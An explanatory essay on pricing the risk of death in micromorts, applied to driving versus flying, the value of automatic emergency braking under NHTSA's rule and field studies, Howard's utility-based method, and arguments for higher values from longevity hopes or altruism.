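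The average risk for one person in a car is about 5.3 micromorts per 1,000 miles, so someone who travels 12,000 miles a year faces about 64 micromorts. The death rate that usually appears in the news would overstate this risk, because it includes pedestrians, motorcyclists and everyone in the vehicle. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an official estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. That equals 11 micromorts per 1,000 miles, which would give the same traveler 132 a year.

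She can then adjust for her own circumstances. If she drives sober, wears a seat belt and mostly uses motorways, her risk might be half the average. It is unlikely to be as low as a hundredth, because careful driving doesn't stop other people from hitting her.

This adjustment matters as much as the value per micromort. A feature that prevents 15% of deaths is worth about $1,160 over ten years to the average driver, but $580 to someone with half the risk. Careful drivers gain less from most safety equipment because their risk is already lower.

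Advertised percentages also tend to refer to one type of crash. If that type accounts for a tenth of her risk and a feature prevents half of those crashes, the feature removes 5% of her risk, not 50%.

### A 500-mile trip by car or by air

The same method works for a single journey, with no need to discount. Suppose someone travelling alone can drive 500 miles in eight hours or fly in five, including a total of 30 miles by car to and from the airports. She values her time at $20 an hour. Driving costs her $100 in fuel and wear. Flying costs $180 for the ticket and $40 for the car travel. These costs are illustrative, but the risks are American averages.

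| | Car | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 | $220 |
| Time | $160 | $100 |
| Risk of death, at $14.20 per micromort | $38 | $2 |
| Total | $298 | $322 |

Driving carries about 2.65 micromorts and flying about 0.17, almost all of it on the way to and from the airports. The car is still $24 cheaper overall. Flying is the better choice if she values a micromort at more than about $24. It is also better, by about $10, if she values avoiding the risk of injury on the road as much as avoiding the risk of death.

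Small changes in the other costs matter just as much. If her time is worth $30 an hour, flying is $6 cheaper at the official value. If a friend with the same preferences joins her, they need two plane tickets but only one car, so driving is about $110 cheaper for the pair, even though two people now face the risk of driving.

### What automatic emergency braking is worth

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then brakes if the driver hasn't, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule requiring it on all new cars and light trucks. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians by day and night.

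Most new cars already had some form of automatic emergency braking, so NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* covers only the improvement from existing systems to ones that meet the rule. It estimates that better systems on one year's new vehicles would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries over those vehicles' lifetimes. They would cost $354 million in 2020 dollars, and the benefits would be about 21 times as large at a 3% discount rate.

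If Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, the cost is about $22 per vehicle. That includes about $18 for software. NHTSA also expects one vehicle in twenty to need an extra sensor, which works out to about $90 for each of those vehicles.

Most of the benefit goes to people outside the buyer's car. Of the 362 people saved, 238 are pedestrians. The other 124 would have died in rear-end crashes, some of them in the other car. Per vehicle, the rule prevents about 15 micromorts for pedestrians and 8 for people in cars. If half of those 8 are prevented for people in the buyer's own car, they avoid only about 4 micromorts over the car's life, worth about $55.

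Preventing injuries adds a lot to the value of a safety feature. NHTSA values each injury by its severity, from about $66,000 for a minor one to $6.4 million for a critical one, compared with $11.9 million for a death. By those values, the injuries prevented are worth 2.75 times as much as the deaths prevented in rear-end crashes, but only about 0.3 times as much in pedestrian crashes. This means no single multiplier for injuries suits every safety feature.

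If the buyer values injuries in the same proportion, the improvement is worth about $205 to the people in her car, or $170 after discounting. It would still be worth several times its cost if she used half the official value per micromort. The protection for pedestrians is worth more than $200 in addition, before adding injuries or discounting, but that benefit goes to strangers.

### How well the systems work

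Studies of cars already on the road give much less consistent answers about how many deaths the technology prevents. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together carmakers, NHTSA and the research organisation MITRE, matched police crash reports with manufacturers' records of each car's equipment. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports that cars with AEB had up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes that injured someone, with the largest reduction in model years 2021–23.

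That is a large effect on a common type of crash, but it reduces the total risk of death much less. Rear-end crashes made up 31% of American injury crashes in 2019 but only 7% of fatal ones. If they account for 7% of a driver's own risk, and AEB cuts deaths by the same 60%, it removes about 4% of her risk. For the average driver, that is about 2.7 micromorts a year, worth roughly $330 over ten years, not counting the injuries avoided. This estimate is too high, because her brakes can't stop another driver from hitting her from behind.

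The evidence that AEB protects pedestrians is weaker. An earlier PARTS study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, found that pedestrian AEB cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. IIHS had previously estimated that it cut pedestrian crashes by 25–27%.

Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024) report much larger benefits in *AI at the Wheel*. They used police reports of all crashes in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to study driver-assistance packages, which usually combine AEB with features such as lane-departure and blind-spot warnings. Manufacturers often add these features to the expensive versions of a model first. For example, the top version of the Acura MDX got them in 2015 and the middle version in 2018. They compared versions of the same model before and after the change, and estimated that the packages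 cut all accidents by more than half and fatal ones by nearly two-thirds.

If that were right, a package would spare the average driver about 42 micromorts a year and be worth about $5,100 over ten years, 15 times as much as the estimate for AEB alone. Lane-departure features account for some of the gap, because they address crashes that AEB can't prevent. But the effect looks too large. One of the estimates is a cut of almost 60% in all accidents, while rear-end and sideswipe crashes together made up only about 45% of American crashes in 2019. The packages would have to prevent all of those and many others. The researchers also counted accidents without adjusting for miles driven, so any difference in how much people used the newer cars would affect the result.

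Maheshri and colleagues argue against requiring the technology. They say buyers know its benefits and on average seem willing to pay for it, and that the extra benefit to other road users is probably small. NHTSA's figures are strong evidence against the last point, since two-thirds of the deaths its rule would prevent are pedestrian deaths. Even a perfectly informed buyer would pay nothing to protect pedestrians if she cared only about her own safety.

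American road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, but too many other things changed to tell how much of the fall was due to automatic emergency braking (AEB). In *Crash Injuries and Fatalities in the United States*, Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026) examine more directly how injuries and deaths changed after AEB became standard.

### What a buyer can still choose

Few buyers of new cars now decide whether to have automatic emergency braking (AEB). Under a voluntary agreement from 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so even for heavy pickups and vans. But the agreement's performance standard is very low. A system can meet it by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles per hour.

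The stricter federal rule is still years away. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, announced in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that it had sued to overturn the rule. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it said that 2025 models still struggle to avoid crashes at high speed and in poor light. The public can still comment on the proposal, so the delay isn't final.

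Until then, the useful comparison is between good systems and weak ones. The American Automobile Association tested four 2026 models at junctions, and all four avoided a crash in the standard tests. When another vehicle turned into their path, three of the four hit it, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). A buyer who reads only that a car "has AEB" can't tell how much risk the system removes, and so can't do the second step of the calculation.

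### Whose value should she use?

The official $14.20 is based on what American workers accepted for facing danger. That doesn't mean she should pay the same. She may have less money or more dependents than they did, and some of those workers may have misjudged their risks.

The average is still a sensible place to start. If people in similar circumstances mostly know their own interests, what they pay for safety is evidence of what it is worth to someone like her. She can then adjust that figure, for instance to between $7 and $10 if her income is half the average.

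Even if she isn't sure which value is right, she should pick one and use it for every risk. Suppose she pays $280 for a car feature that removes 10 micromorts, but refuses to spend the same amount on a safer staircase that would remove 140. She is paying $28 per micromort for the car feature while refusing to pay $2 per micromort for the staircase. If she spent the $280 on the staircase instead, she would remove 130 more micromorts for the same money.

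### Howard's method

Ronald Howard, who devised the micromort, thought people should derive the price from their own preferences instead of other people's behaviour. His method, which dates from around 1980, starts from how much someone expects to spend each year and how long she expects to live, then takes into account how she feels about gambling with her standard of living.

Suppose she spends $50,000 a year and expects to live another 40 years. She imagines an even chance of either raising her yearly spending by some amount, r, or cutting it by half that amount, for the rest of her life. The largest r she would accept measures her tolerance for risk. If that r is $20,000, she would accept an even chance of living on $70,000 or $40,000 a year, but no larger gamble of this kind.

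A simple version of the model gives a life with yearly spending c a utility of 1 − e^(−c/r), and gives immediate death a utility of 0. Dividing the utility of being alive by the utility of one more dollar, as in the standard formula, gives:

VSL = A·r·(e^(c/r) − 1)

A is the present value of $1 a year for the rest of her life, which is $23.11 at a 3% interest rate. With these numbers, her VSL is about $5.2 million, or $5.17 per micromort. Howard's full version also allows for an uncertain lifespan and for how she would trade a longer life against a more comfortable one.

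| Largest r she would accept | Price per micromort | Risk above which no payment is enough |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $9.37 | 3.6% |
| $20,000 | $5.17 | 8.2% |
| $25,000 | $3.69 | 13.5% |

Howard illustrated willingness to accept with an imaginary black pill that carries a small chance of instant death, and willingness to pay with a white pill that removes a risk the person already faces. In the example with r at $20,000, both amounts are about $517 for a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the price of one micromort.

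The gap between the two prices widens as the risk grows. At a 1% risk, she would pay $49,000 for the white pill and want $55,000 to take the black one. At 5%, the amounts are $205,000 and $411,000. Above 8.2%, no payment would persuade her to take the black pill. A fixed price per micromort therefore works for risks up to about 1 in 1,000, which covers a year of almost any kind of travel, but it doesn't work for a dangerous operation.

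The method requires her to think about her own life, but she still has to guess. Few people have ever faced a gamble on their spending for life, and changing r from $20,000 to $15,000 raises the price by 80%. The official $14.20 fits someone in the same position whose r is about $12,900, which is not an extreme level of caution. The simple version also leaves out her family's welfare and any preference for one kind of death over another.

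### If she might live for thousands of years

Some people argue for a value hundreds of times higher. They think advanced artificial intelligence may end ageing within their lifetimes, so someone who dies in a crash today could lose far more than 50 years of life.

One version of the calculation starts with a VSL of $10 million, based on 50 more years of life worth $200,000 each. It then adds a 10% chance of living another 100,000 years, which is 10,000 expected years. If each of those is worth $100,000, the VSL rises to about $1 billion, or $1,000 per micromort. For a careful driver who faces 28 micromorts a year, the expected loss from driving would then be $28,000 a year instead of $280.

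The table shows what the same price implies for other choices.

| Choice | Micromorts | At $14.20 each | At $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-mile walk to a shop in Britain | 0.013 | $0.18 | $13 |
| Nonstop US flight | 0.01 | $0.14 | $10 |
| 20-mile drive in the US | 0.11 | $1.50 | $106 |
| 500-mile drive in the US | 2.65 | $38 | $2,650 |
| A year of average US driving | 64 | $900 | $64,000 |

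Someone who gives up driving for this reason but still crosses the road to buy a sandwich isn't applying her own price. Staying at home also carries risks, from inactivity and loneliness.

She couldn't afford to pay this price to remove every risk. A young American adult faces at least 1,000 micromorts a year from all causes, so removing them at $1,000 each would cost at least $1 million a year. As she spent more on safety, each remaining dollar would matter more to her, so the price she would pay per micromort would fall. With logarithmic utility, cutting her other spending by three-quarters would reduce that price to a quarter, or $250. The argument could still justify a very cautious life, but she could never pay the $1 billion.

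The result also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, 100,000 years are worth only 30% more than 50 years, and a 10% chance of living that long would add about 3% to her VSL. It is debatable whether people should discount their own future happiness like money. But even without discounting, the total shrinks if she thinks a life of 100,000 years is less than 100 times as good as one of 1,000.

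Uncertainty about the premises is a bigger problem. With a 1% chance of living 1,000 more years, the same arithmetic raises the VSL only from $10 million to $11 million. With a 50% chance of living a million more years, it gives $50 billion. Nobody has evidence to show which premises are right, and the results differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

It is even uncertain whether the argument supports driving less or more. The figure of $100,000 a year assumes a 52% chance of a good future worth $500,000 a year and a 31% chance of a bad one worth −$500,000 a year. If a bad year is worth −$1 million instead, the average becomes −$50,000, which would support driving more.

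The argument is easier to judge as a choice between probabilities. Suppose she expects the change in 20 years and would otherwise drive an average amount until then. That driving adds about 1,300 micromorts, which lowers a 10% chance of a very long life to about 9.99%. She can ask what she would give up for 20 years to get that hundredth of a percentage point back. Someone who takes the possibility seriously might reasonably pay several times the official price for the reduction in risk from a safer car, but giving up driving altogether requires much more confidence in the premises than anyone has reason for.

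### If her death would cost other people

Another argument for a higher value comes from people who devote their careers or incomes to helping others. An ordinary VSL covers mainly what the traveller herself would lose, but her death would also hurt the people she would have helped, so she should take fewer risks than someone who lives only for herself.

The reasoning is sound, but the effect is often smaller than it seems. Suppose she expects to work 60 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for another 50 years. That is 144,000 hours, so each micromort takes away about nine minutes of expected work. At British death rates, cycling a mile instead of driving it adds about 0.02 micromorts, or 11 seconds of lost work. If the bicycle gets her to work ten minutes sooner, she will do more good by cycling, even without counting the benefits of exercise.

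If each hour of her work is worth $100 to other people, nine minutes are worth about $14. Adding that to the official price per micromort roughly doubles it. The increase is smaller if someone else would do most of the work in her place.

For a donor, the amount can be surprisingly low. Someone who gives away $20,000 a year for 40 years would donate $800,000 in all, so one micromort costs her charities 80 cents. If she pays for her own safety with money that she would otherwise donate, protecting her future donations justifies spending at most 80 cents per micromort. This limit is the same however many lives the charity saves per dollar, because the money she spends on a safer car could have saved lives too. Anything more that she spends has to be for her own sake or for the people who would miss her.
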